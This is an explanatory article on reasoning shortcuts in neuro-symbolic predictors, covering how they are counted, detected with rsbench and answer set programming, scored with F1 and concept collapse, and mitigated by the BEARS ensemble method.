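# Detecting and mitigating reasoning shortcuts: the work of Andrea Passerini's group since 2024

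## What is a reasoning shortcut, and why do correct answers not reveal it?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies rules written by people. A common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, works in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor turns a raw input such as a photograph into concepts, which are human-readable properties like "red light" or "the digit 3". Then an inference layer applies the rules, also called prior knowledge, to those concepts to derive the final answer, called the label. Researchers have proposed such predictors for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where answers have to respect safety rules and people want to see the reasons behind each answer. They also hope to reuse concept extractors, since a network that recognises red lights under one set of traffic rules should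 recognise them under another.

That hope depends on the concepts matching their names, which standard training does not check. Concept supervision, or training on examples whose concepts people have annotated, is expensive, so developers usually supply only the labels. A model can then predict the right labels from the wrong concepts. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues named this failure a reasoning shortcut in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023).

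Much of the theory comes from a group at the University of Trento: Emanuele Marconato, Samuele Bortolotti, Stefano Teso and Andrea Passerini. Emile van Krieken of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Antonio Vergari of the University of Edinburgh and Paolo Morettin, also at Trento, co-wrote several papers with them. In July 2026, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues published an overview of the results, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

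### The driving example

The standard illustration is a self-driving car described in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023). Its network detects green lights, red lights and pedestrians in a camera image. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go.

Suppose the network has learned to swap two of these concepts, so that it outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. The table compares its answers with the correct ones, first under the ordinary rule and then under a rule for ambulances, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road.

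| True scene | Predicted concepts | Car: correct / model | Ambulance in an emergency: correct / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go / go | go / go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stop / stop | go / stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stop / stop | stop / **go** |
| Both | Both | stop / stop | stop / stop |

The model makes no errors under the ordinary rule. More images would not help, because the four rows already cover every combination of the two concepts. But when developers move the concept extractor into the ambulance, the ambulance drives on even when a pedestrian is in front of it.

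Shortcuts also do damage before any such move. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation attributes the stop to a red light that is not there. Formal verification, which uses logic to check properties such as "the car always stops for pedestrians", would check the wrong concept. However, Marconato and colleagues state in the overview that shortcuts do no harm where users want only accurate labels that obey the rules.

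### Why training does not separate the two models

The group's experiments focus on three architectures. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) places neural networks inside a probabilistic logic program, where a label's probability is the total probability of all concept combinations from which the rules derive it. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduces the Semantic Loss, a training penalty that grows with the probability a network assigns to outputs that break the rules. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that training can push a network towards satisfying the rules as fully as possible.

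DeepProbLog is trained to raise the total probability of the correct label, whichever concepts that probability comes from. For an image labeled "stop", the network can put all its probability on "red light only" or all of it on "pedestrian only". The total for "stop" is 1 either way, so training favors neither. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues proved more generally that a DeepProbLog model fits the training labels as well as possible exactly when its predicted concepts satisfy the rules, given the label, on every training example. The true concepts meet that condition, but other concepts may meet it as well. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also linked shortcuts to the optima of the training loss.

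Changing the architecture does not remove the problem. When a network assigns all its probability to one combination of concepts, all three methods give the label that ordinary logic does. In the NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues showed that the three methods therefore share the same deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always maps the same true concepts to the same wrong ones with certainty.

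### Counting the shortcuts

To count these shortcuts, the NeurIPS paper sets the images aside and looks only at how true concepts turn into predicted ones. Write g for a combination of true concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light". The concept map α gives the combination α(g) that the model predicts in its place. The correct map is the identity, α(g) = g. Write β for the rules, seen as a function from concepts to labels. A map fits the training data if it preserves every label:

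β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The number of deterministic reasoning shortcuts is the number of maps that fit, minus one for the identity:

shortcuts = #{α ∈ A : β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

Here A is the set of maps that the concept extractor is able to learn. (The 2023 theorem counts all the maps that fit, including the correct one; the 2026 overview subtracts it.)

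The formula assumes that the concepts can be recovered from the input, so that each image corresponds to exactly one combination of true concepts. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van would violate this assumption. The formula also assumes that the concepts determine the label, so that two scenes with the same concepts never have different correct answers. Otherwise, an optimal model can mix several maps that do not fit individually, and the formula does not count that mixture. The overview treats both assumptions as satisfied for sums of handwritten digits and for the group's main driving dataset. The driving case looks less secure, since the NeurIPS paper reports that many annotations mark the concepts required for a left turn as absent.

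To apply the formula to a small example, take two bits as concepts and let the label be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. A map can send each of the four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. To preserve the label, a map must keep 00 and 11 within the pair {00, 11}, and 01 and 10 within the pair {01, 10}. That leaves two choices for each combination, so 2⁴ = 16 maps preserve the label. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts, even though the training data contain all four combinations. Some of the 15 merge combinations, for instance by sending both 01 and 10 to 01, while others only rearrange them.

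If the same extractor instead reads each bit separately, it can only leave the bit alone, swap 0 and 1, always output 0, or always output 1. The two constant options make every XOR equal to 0, so they give the wrong label in half the cases. Swapping always gives the correct label, because flipping both bits does not change whether they differ, so one of the 15 shortcuts remains. If there are three bits and the label is whether their sum is odd, swapping fails too, because flipping all three bits always changes the label.

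If the data cover every combination and the extractor can learn any map, each label that follows from M different combinations multiplies the number of fitting maps by M^M. In the car example, restricted to red lights and pedestrians, "stop" follows from three combinations and "go" from one, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps fit, of which 26 are shortcuts. BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, has 21 concepts. For its actions "move forward" and "stop" alone, Marconato and colleagues counted 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ fitting maps, a number with 692 digits.

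There can be even more wrong models than this. With DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, if two maps fit, a probabilistic mixture of them also fits, provided the network can express it. Two such maps can therefore yield infinitely many optimal models.

### Four causes

Each part of the formula corresponds to a cause of shortcuts, and also to a place where a remedy can act.

The rules enter through β. With two binary concepts, the rule "label = 2 × C₁ + C₂" gives each of the four combinations its own label, so no shortcut is possible. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives three combinations the same label, so a model can confuse them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis by treating the search for a concept map as a constraint satisfaction problem. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, like the one that makes "pedestrian"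 and "red light" interchangeable in the car's rule.

The more cases the training data covers, the more conditions a map has to meet. If a model learns digits only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, it can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because the new sums fix 5 and 3, and the old ones then fix 4 and 2. Even complete coverage can leave shortcuts, as in XOR, where 15 remained.

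The condition β(α(g)) = β(g) reflects a training loss that rewards only correct labels. Developers can add a second goal, for example that a decoder network must be able to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts. Maps that merge different combinations then no longer achieve the best score. For XOR, this cuts the 16 fitting maps to four, three of which are shortcuts. These three remain because they only shuffle combinations, and a decoder can undo a shuffle.

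The set A contains the maps the model can learn. Reading the two bits separately shrank it from 256 maps to four. A is the easiest of the four factors to change when the input splits into separate objects, as a pair of digits does, but a street scene is harder to divide.

### Whether trained networks take them

The count establishes that a task has shortcuts, but not that training ends in one. Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does in the NeurIPS paper by training models from different random starting points until they had 30 near-optimal ones for each architecture. On the three-bit task, all the models had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, with all 100 digit pairs in the training data, the share of models that had learned one was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When they made the extractor read each bit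 or digit separately, the share fell to zero in every case.

That remedy failed in a further test, where the data included only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The even pairs came from four sums: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A model that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets all four sums right. Although every extractor read the digits one at a time, the models' F1 score for concepts (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) was below 1. Their F1 score for labels, which are the sums, was 85.1 for DeepProbLog, 99.3 for the Semantic Loss and 98.1 for Logic Tensor Networks, so the last two would have looked nearly perfect to someone who checked only the sums.

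The results on BDD-OIA are harder to interpret. Trained on labels alone, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the labels and 39.4 on the concepts. With concept supervision, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the label score fell to 68.2. A label score near 70 is far from the perfect fit that the theory assumes, so some of the concept errors must be ordinary mistakes. The 21-point gap in concept score between training with and without concept supervision is a better measure of the effect of shortcuts. The errors also suggest shortcuts because, for some actions, the label-only model predicted the same concepts whatever the true ones were.

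The quick M^M calculation in the NeurIPS paper does not apply when an extractor reads objects separately. The researchers left that count to future work with automated tools, which the group later built. They found no general recipe for avoiding shortcuts, because the remedies they tried worked on some models and tasks and failed on others. They also assumed that the rules were given and correct, and expected that models that learn their rules along with their concepts would probably have the same problem.

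## How can shortcuts be found before and after training?

Developers cannot detect a shortcut from correct labels alone. Before training, they can use the rules and the training data to work out whether a task allows shortcuts. After training, they can compare a model's predicted concepts with annotated ones. In 2024, Samuele Bortolotti, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues released *rsbench*, a benchmark suite that supports both checks. It contains tasks with known rules, programs that generate new data, code for scoring concepts, and a tool, countrss, that counts shortcuts.

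### The tasks

The suite covers arithmetic, logic and driving. These are five of its data sets:

| Data set | Training input | Label | Training / test / out-of-distribution examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half | Two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 | Their sum | 2,940 / 420 / 1,080 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Two handwritten digits, both even or both odd | Their sum | 6,720 / 960 / 5,040 |
| Kand-Logic | Three images, each with three colored shapes | Whether the images fit the same pattern | 4,000 / 1,000 / none |
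| BDD-OIA | A real dashcam image | Which of four driving actions are safe | 16,082 / 4,572 / none |
| SDD-OIA | A rendered street scene | Which of four driving actions are safe | 6,820 / 1,464 / 1,000 |

The two addition tasks leave out most digit pairs on purpose. MNAdd-Half has only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The sums with 0 force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. But a network that answers only with digits from 0 to 4 can get the other two sums right by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The two incorrect readings are the task's only shortcuts. Addition with all 100 digit pairs has no shortcuts if the same network reads each digit separately, because 0 + 0 = 0 forces it to read 0 correctly, and adding 0 to any other digit then forces it to read that digit correctly too. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based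 Models* (2026) therefore uses the full task as a shortcut-free reference.

In Kand-Logic, each input has nine objects, each with a shape and a color, so the model has to predict 18 concepts with three possible values each. A pattern might be "all shapes have the same color" or "exactly two objects have the same shape". A model can confuse shape with color whenever either one leads to the right label.

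BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red light" and "obstacle", and four actions (forward, stop, left and right). Its images come from real roads, so researchers cannot freely choose which combinations of concepts appear in them. SDD-OIA keeps the concepts, actions and rules but renders the images in the 3D program Blender. Its generator picks a label, chooses concepts that lead to it, and draws a matching scene. Researchers can therefore control which combinations a model sees in training, and so which shortcuts it can learn. They can also change the rules afterwards. In the 1,000 out-of-distribution examples, a vehicle may cross a red light in an emergency, like the ambulance in the driving example.

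Other generators produce systems of equations with handwritten digits, random logical formulas over bits, and 3D scenes in which the model looks for two objects of the same shape and color (CLE4EVR). Later work has reused several of these tasks. For example, *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) includes BDD-OIA, Kand-Logic and CLE4EVR in a benchmark of 18 tasks.

### Counting shortcuts before training

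The shortcuts in MNAdd-EvenOdd can be counted by hand. Its even sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and its odd sums are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. Suppose the network reads 4 as some digit t. To get 4 + 6 = 10 right, it has to read 6 as 10 − t. The other even sums then force it to read 0 as t − 4, 8 as 12 − t and 2 as t − 2. These are all digits only if t is between 4 and 9, so there are six ways to read the even digits. There are also six ways to read the odd digits, so 6 × 6 = 36 maps fit the training data, and all but the correct one are shortcuts, which makes 35.

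*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* also reports 35, but the *rsbench* website gives 49. The website's count probably includes the correct map and also allows the network to read 4 or 9 as "10", which gives 7 × 7 = 49.

Most tasks are too large for this kind of algebra, so countrss turns the count into a problem for existing logic software. It starts by representing each candidate map as a binary matrix, a grid of zeros and ones. Each row stands for a true value and each column for a predicted value, and a 1 shows which predicted value the model outputs for the true one. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this in the 2026 overview with the car that swaps red lights and pedestrians:

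| True value | Predicted: red light | Predicted: no red light | Predicted: pedestrian | Predicted: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tool then writes a logical formula whose variables are the cells of the matrix. Part of the formula ensures that the matrix describes a map, for example by allowing exactly one 1 in each row. The rest requires that, for every combination of true concepts in the data, the predicted concepts lead to the same label as the true concepts under the rules. The swap meets this requirement for all four combinations of red light and pedestrian. A matrix that turns both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" into "no pedestrian" does not, because the car would drive on when a pedestrian is in front of it and the light is not red.

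Each solution of the formula is a map that fits the training data, so counting these maps is model counting, the task of counting the solutions of a logical formula. The car example has 2! × 4² = 32 candidate maps, because the true concepts can be matched to the predicted ones in two orders, and each concept can keep its value, flip it, always be "yes" or always be "no". Only the correct map and the swap fit the training data. The earlier count for the same rule was 26 shortcuts because the extractor could learn any map, including maps that treat the scene as a whole.

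With three bits there are 3! × 4³ = 384 candidates. The number that survives depends on the rule and on the training data:

| Training data | Label is AND (all bits are 1) | Label is XOR (the sum is odd) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

These totals include the correct map, so with full data AND has 5 shortcuts and XOR has 23. For AND, the survivors are the six ways of ordering the three bits. XOR also allows a model to flip exactly two bits, because two flips do not change whether the sum is odd. It can flip no bits or any of three pairs, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 maps. (The earlier three-bit example had no shortcuts because a single network read every bit in the same way.)

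A single example rules out much less. If the example is 111 with label 1 under AND, each predicted bit has to be 1. Keeping the value and always answering 1 are the only two of the four treatments that do this, so 2³ × 6 = 48 candidates remain. An example with label 0 only rules out the prediction 111, which leaves (64 − 8) × 6 = 336. These are counts of matrices, and some matrices describe the same map because the order of two bits makes no difference if both are constant. The 48 matrices describe 34 different maps. With full data, no constants remain, so the number of matrices equals the number of maps.

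On small tasks, countrss can find the exact number of shortcuts. For larger tasks, the recommended tool is ApproxMC, which estimates the number of solutions. It adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, counts those that remain and scales up the result. The user sets the margin of error and how often the estimate may fall outside it.

The count assumes that the input reveals the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the extractor processes each concept separately. Without the last assumption, 823,543 maps would fit the AND task instead of 6, and 65,536 would fit XOR instead of 24. Marconato and colleagues state that the counting formula would then need orders of magnitude more variables than current solvers can handle. A low count therefore gives little assurance about a network that processes a whole street scene at once.

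Size is a problem even with the restriction. Kand-Logic has 3¹⁸ combinations of concepts, about 387 million, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* argues that countrss cannot go through them all. The rules can be large too. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, BDD-OIA's rules take 31 clauses and Kand-Logic's take 129,648. Bortolotti and colleagues gave no shortcut count for BDD-OIA, the suite's only real driving task.

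### Checking whether any shortcut exists

One shortcut is enough to show that a task is unsafe, so a developer checking for safety does not need the full count. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, which Akihiro Takemura, Katsumi Inoue and Masaaki Nishino presented at the KR conference in July 2026, describes a procedure for this check. The procedure uses answer set programming, a language in which the user describes a search problem with logical rules and a solver looks for solutions. The program first checks that the intended map satisfies the task's constraints, then excludes that map and searches for another that also satisfies them. If the search finds nothing, the task has no shortcuts among the maps it covered.

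An exhaustive search is safer than checking only for swaps, which can miss some shortcuts. Suppose a network reads three symbols that stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each symbol is one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the network can read 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 0 without breaking any.

The result depends on which maps the search includes. Takemura and colleagues proved most of their results for one-to-one maps, in which the network uses every concept exactly once. Under that restriction, their program finds no shortcuts in MNAdd-Half. Without it, the program finds the same two shortcuts as the rsbench website, both of which map two different digits to the same one. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to use every digit, so the one-to-one result would be falsely reassuring here. The unrestricted search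 is the one to trust unless the architecture enforces one-to-one maps.

The researchers searched for shortcuts in eight rsbench tasks, stopping each search at 10,000 maps. Every search took less than 0.6 seconds. BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA reached the limit even with only one-to-one maps. However, for the driving and object tasks, the researchers used two to eight made-up examples instead of the training set. More data can remove shortcuts but not add them, so if a search found none on a few examples, there would be none on the full data either. Shortcuts found on a few examples may disappear with more data, so the searches don't show how many would remain with all 16,082 BDD-OIA training images.

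The same paper describes a repair method. Whenever the program finds a shortcut, it picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong and specifies that output's meaning, which in practice requires someone to know the right answer. The arithmetic tasks needed this for one or two outputs. BDD-OIA needed it for all 21 of its outputs, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. On SDD-OIA, the method reportedly did not succeed within its limit of 100 rounds. This seems inconsistent with the algorithm as described, because each round specifies a new output and SDD-OIA also has only 21.

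Choosing questions well can reduce the number needed. In one small addition problem with seven one-to-one shortcuts, two questions about the meaning of individual outputs were enough to identify the right map. But Takemura and colleagues proved that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every task. Deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is hard in a similar sense (coNP-complete).

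### Scoring concepts after training

The task analysis shows what a model could learn. To see what it did learn, researchers compare its predicted concepts with annotations, usually by means of the F1 score. For "red light", precision is the share of the model's "red light" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual red lights that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

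The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers often average it over all concepts. It is more informative than accuracy when a concept is rare. If 2% of images show a pedestrian, a model that never predicts one has 98% accuracy but an F1 of 0 on that concept.

A confusion matrix shows where the errors are. The following one describes a model that has learned one of the MNAdd-Half shortcuts, tested on 100 images of each digit:

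| True digit | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 | Read as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

This model gets every training sum right. Its F1 score is 1 for the digits 0 and 1, but 0 for the other three digits, so its average F1 is 0.4.

The matrix also shows that the model merges 2 and 4. Bortolotti and colleagues introduced a metric for this called concept collapse. It equals 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible concept values and p is the number that the model uses at least once. The model above never outputs 4, so it uses four of the five possible values and its collapse is 0.2. A value near 1 means that the model maps many different concepts to a few.

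Collapse cannot detect a shortcut that only swaps concepts. The car that confuses red lights with pedestrians still predicts all four combinations of the two, so p = m and its collapse is 0, the same as for a perfect model. F1 does reveal the swap. Collapse is also sensitive to noise if its definition is applied literally. If the model above predicted 4 for a single image, its collapse would fall from 0.2 to 0.

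All these metrics need annotated concepts to fill in the rows of the matrix. The rsbench data sets include annotations, but developers often have none. They can annotate a small test set, although rare concepts may hardly appear in it. Without any annotations, they can train several models and treat disagreement between the models' concepts as a warning sign of a shortcut.

### What the scores showed

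In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues used the suite and concluded that learning good concepts is a "far-from-solved problem" for both ordinary neural networks and neuro-symbolic models.

Concept scores are less reliable for ordinary networks. These networks do not output named concepts, so researchers have to use a probe, a separate method for detecting concepts in a network's internal activity. Probes are noisy, so a low score can mean either that the network lacks the concept or that the probe failed to detect it. DeepProbLog outputs its concepts directly, so its concept scores do not have this problem.

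Those scores can be very low. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, report that standard DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 4% on MNAdd-EvenOdd and 25% on Kand-Logic. They then built a version that compares each new image with a few labeled examples and picks the concept whose examples are most similar, while also learning to satisfy the rules. With one labeled example of each concept, concept F1 rose to 96% on MNAdd-EvenOdd and 94% on Kand-Logic. The low scores therefore do not mean that the images are too hard to read, since about ten labeled digits supplied the missing information for MNAdd-EvenOdd.

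## Can a model signal which of its concepts are unreliable?

Even the least demanding remedy so far requires someone to label one example per concept, and developers may not know which concepts need labels most. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) accepted that some shortcuts will remain and instead tried to make the model uncertain about the concepts these shortcuts affect. Users of such a "shortcut-aware" model can rely on the concepts it predicts with confidence and check the others.

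The method, BEARS ("BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts"), has to meet three requirements. The model should be accurate and confident about concepts that no shortcut affects, and unconfident about the rest. It should still predict the labels accurately, and it should not depend on expensive concept annotations.

### Averaging two wrong models

BEARS builds on the observation that two models with different shortcuts can be more informative together than either is alone. Suppose that model A calls both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while model B calls both "pedestrian". The table shows what happens when developers average their predictions:

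| True scene | Model A | Model B | Average | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Pedestrian only | 50% red light only, 50% pedestrian only | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light only | Pedestrian only | 50% red light only, 50% pedestrian only | Stop |
| Both | Red light only | Pedestrian only | 50% red light only, 50% pedestrian only | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | 100% neither | Go |

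Each model is certain of its concepts and often wrong. The average is just as confused, but it shows the confusion as a 50/50 split. It still gives "stop" a probability of 100% in the first three rows, because both of the combinations it considers lead to that action. If both models recognize green lights, the average also stays certain about those. (The example takes this for granted. The stop rule alone would not teach a model what a green light is.)

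The split becomes useful when developers reuse the concepts in the ambulance, which may cross red lights. With a pedestrian on the road, model A alone would choose "go" with full confidence. The average gives "go" and "stop" 50% each, and developers can program the ambulance to brake or alert the driver in such cases.

The same reasoning applies to other tasks. Under the two assumptions behind the counting formula, every model that gets all the labels right is a weighted mixture of concept maps that fit the training data. Marconato and colleagues look for the mixture with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

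H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all concept combinations c.

Entropy is 0 if one combination gets all the probability, and log n if n combinations share it equally. If all the fitting maps assign the same combination to an input, every mixture of them has zero entropy there. If they assign n different combinations, some mixture has entropy log n. In MNAdd-Half, for example, the three fitting maps read the digit 2 as 2, 3 or 4, so an equal mixture gives each reading a third of the probability. All three maps read 0 as 0, so the mixture gives that reading all the probability.

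### Training models to disagree

Reaching the maximum entropy could take as many networks as there are fitting maps, which is impossible for a task like BDD-OIA. BEARS settles for a small ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, and trains its members one after another. The first is an ordinary neuro-symbolic predictor. Each later member, number t, starts from a new random seed and learns to maximize

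log p_t(label | input) + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁, …, p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t).

Here p_t is the new member's probability distribution over concepts. The first term rewards correct labels, as in normal training.

The second term rewards disagreement with earlier members. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the first member is certain that an image shows only a red light. If the second member gives the same answer, its distribution equals the average of the two and the divergence is 0. If it is certain that the image shows only a pedestrian, the average gives that answer a probability of one half and the divergence is log 2, the highest value possible with two members. Both answers lead to "stop", so the first term is the same for both, and the second term makes training favor the pedestrian answer. If the second member answered "neither",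 the predicted label would be wrong and the first term would drop sharply, so training favors disagreement that keeps the label correct.

The third term rewards uncertainty within each member. If the weights γ₁ and γ₂ are too small, the members tend to converge on the same shortcut. If they are too large, the members differ but predict the labels less accurately. Marconato and colleagues chose the weights for label accuracy and diversity among members. They used five members for the digit and Kand-Logic tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA. After training, BEARS averages the members' concept predictions with equal weight.

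Standard ways of measuring a network's uncertainty tend to miss conflicting shortcuts. MC dropout switches off random neurons in a trained network and averages the results, and the Laplace approximation considers networks whose weights are close to the trained ones. Networks this similar usually share the same shortcut, while a conflicting shortcut may need very different weights. Deep ensembles train several networks from different starting points, so they can find distant solutions. But their training doesn't push the networks towards different concepts, and two networks with very different weights can still assign the same concepts to every image.

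### Measuring overconfidence

To test whether confidence matches accuracy, Marconato and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a model makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence and 43 are correct, its ECE is 0.52. If it makes the same predictions with 50% confidence, its ECE is only 0.07, although no prediction has improved.

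The researchers compared BEARS with the three standard methods and with probabilistic concept-bottleneck models (PCBM), which predict a normal distribution for each concept instead of a single value. The table gives the results for DeepProbLog, where lower is better:

| Method | MNAdd-Half, concepts | MNAdd-Half, concepts, out-of-distribution | MNAdd-Half, labels | BDD-OIA, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
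| DeepProbLog alone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| With MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| With Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| With PCBM | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| With deep ensembles | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| With BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

BEARS had the lowest concept ECE in every column. On MNAdd-Half, it also reduced concept ECE for the other two architectures, from 0.71 to 0.38 for the Semantic Loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 for Logic Tensor Networks. Without BEARS, all three architectures were highly confident in concepts that were mostly wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues' *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* gives later evidence of the same overconfidence.

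BEARS made label predictions somewhat worse. On MNAdd-Half, DeepProbLog's label accuracy stayed at about 99% with BEARS, but its label ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.09. This suggests the ensemble gave correct sums a probability of only about 90%. A mixture of perfectly fitting models would give them 100%, so the ensemble's members probably did not fit the labels perfectly. On BDD-OIA, the label F1 score fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70, while the concept F1 score rose from 0.34 to 0.42.

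A model can have a low ECE without being shortcut-aware. If a model got 43% of digits right and reported 43% confidence for every digit, its ECE would be 0, but users could not tell which concepts were unreliable. The entropy of each digit on MNAdd-Half is more direct evidence. With BEARS, entropy was low for 0 and high for the other digits, while the rival methods were overconfident about those digits.

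The high entropy for 1 probably comes from images of 3, which one of the two shortcuts reads as 1. Neither shortcut misreads images of 1, but the researchers averaged the entropy of each predicted digit over all images. If so, it is reasonable to distrust a prediction of "1".

The absolute ECE values are harder to interpret. DeepProbLog has an out-of-distribution ECE of 0.87 at 39% accuracy, but at that accuracy ECE cannot exceed 0.61 unless the model is sometimes underconfident. The two figures may come from different ways of counting predictions. On BDD-OIA, BEARS has an ECE of 0.58 overall but 0.14, 0.10 and 0.02 on the researchers' three groups of concepts, even though an average over concepts cannot exceed the highest group average. Comparisons between methods in the same column are therefore more reliable than any single value.

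It is also unclear why BEARS works on BDD-OIA. The researchers set γ₂ to 0 on the digit tasks, so the gains there came from disagreement between members. On BDD-OIA, they found that disagreement alone did not produce enough variety, so they set γ₂ to 1 and γ₁ to 0.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from each member being less certain, rather than from members having conflicting shortcuts.

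The main drawback of BEARS is its training time. On MNAdd-Half, each batch took 6.6 times as long for the fifth BEARS member as for a plain DeepProbLog model, and 4.3 times as long as for a deep-ensemble member. Marconato and colleagues say total training time grows linearly with the number of members, but later members may take longer to train than earlier ones, because the training compares each new member with all those before it.

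### Choosing which concepts to annotate

Developers can also use a model's uncertainty to find where annotations would help most. In active learning, a model repeatedly selects the examples it is least certain about, and a person labels them. This works only if the model is uncertain about the concepts it gets wrong.

Marconato and colleagues tested the idea on their version of Kand-Logic, whose training set contains about 36,000 colored shapes. They first gave DeepProbLog the correct shape and color of ten red squares. With these, it learned to predict the labels accurately, but through a shortcut. Then, in each round, they revealed the shape and color of the ten objects with the highest entropy.

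With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries. Plain DeepProbLog leveled off at around 75%, no better than when the researchers picked objects at random, probably because its confidence barely indicated which concepts were wrong. The result is promising for reducing annotation costs, but it comes from one synthetic task in which the researchers had already cut out each object for the network. Finding the objects in a street scene would add another source of error.

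### Why a single network cannot simply be less certain

An ensemble would be unnecessary if a single network could represent the same uncertainty. Most neuro-symbolic predictors cannot do this, because they treat concepts as independent once the input is known. The network gives each concept its own probability, and the model multiplies these to get the probability of a combination of concepts. Assuming independence makes the reasoning step much faster, but van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) that it also pushes networks towards overconfidence.

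The driving example shows the problem. Suppose a network sees a reason to stop and gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplication then gives every combination 0.25:

| Combination | Independent network | Average of models A and B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0.25 | 0.5 | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0.25 | 0.5 | Stop |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | Stop |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | Go |

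The independent network gives "stop" a probability of only 0.75, so training on the labels penalizes its uncertainty. To raise that probability to 1, it must assign probability 1 to at least one of the two concepts. It can remain uncertain about the pedestrian, for instance, only if it assigns probability 1 to the red light.

The ensemble avoids this even though each of its members treats concepts as independent. Models A and B both give "neither" a probability of 0, so their average is also 0. If developers instead averaged the probability of each concept first and then multiplied, they would again get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "neither".

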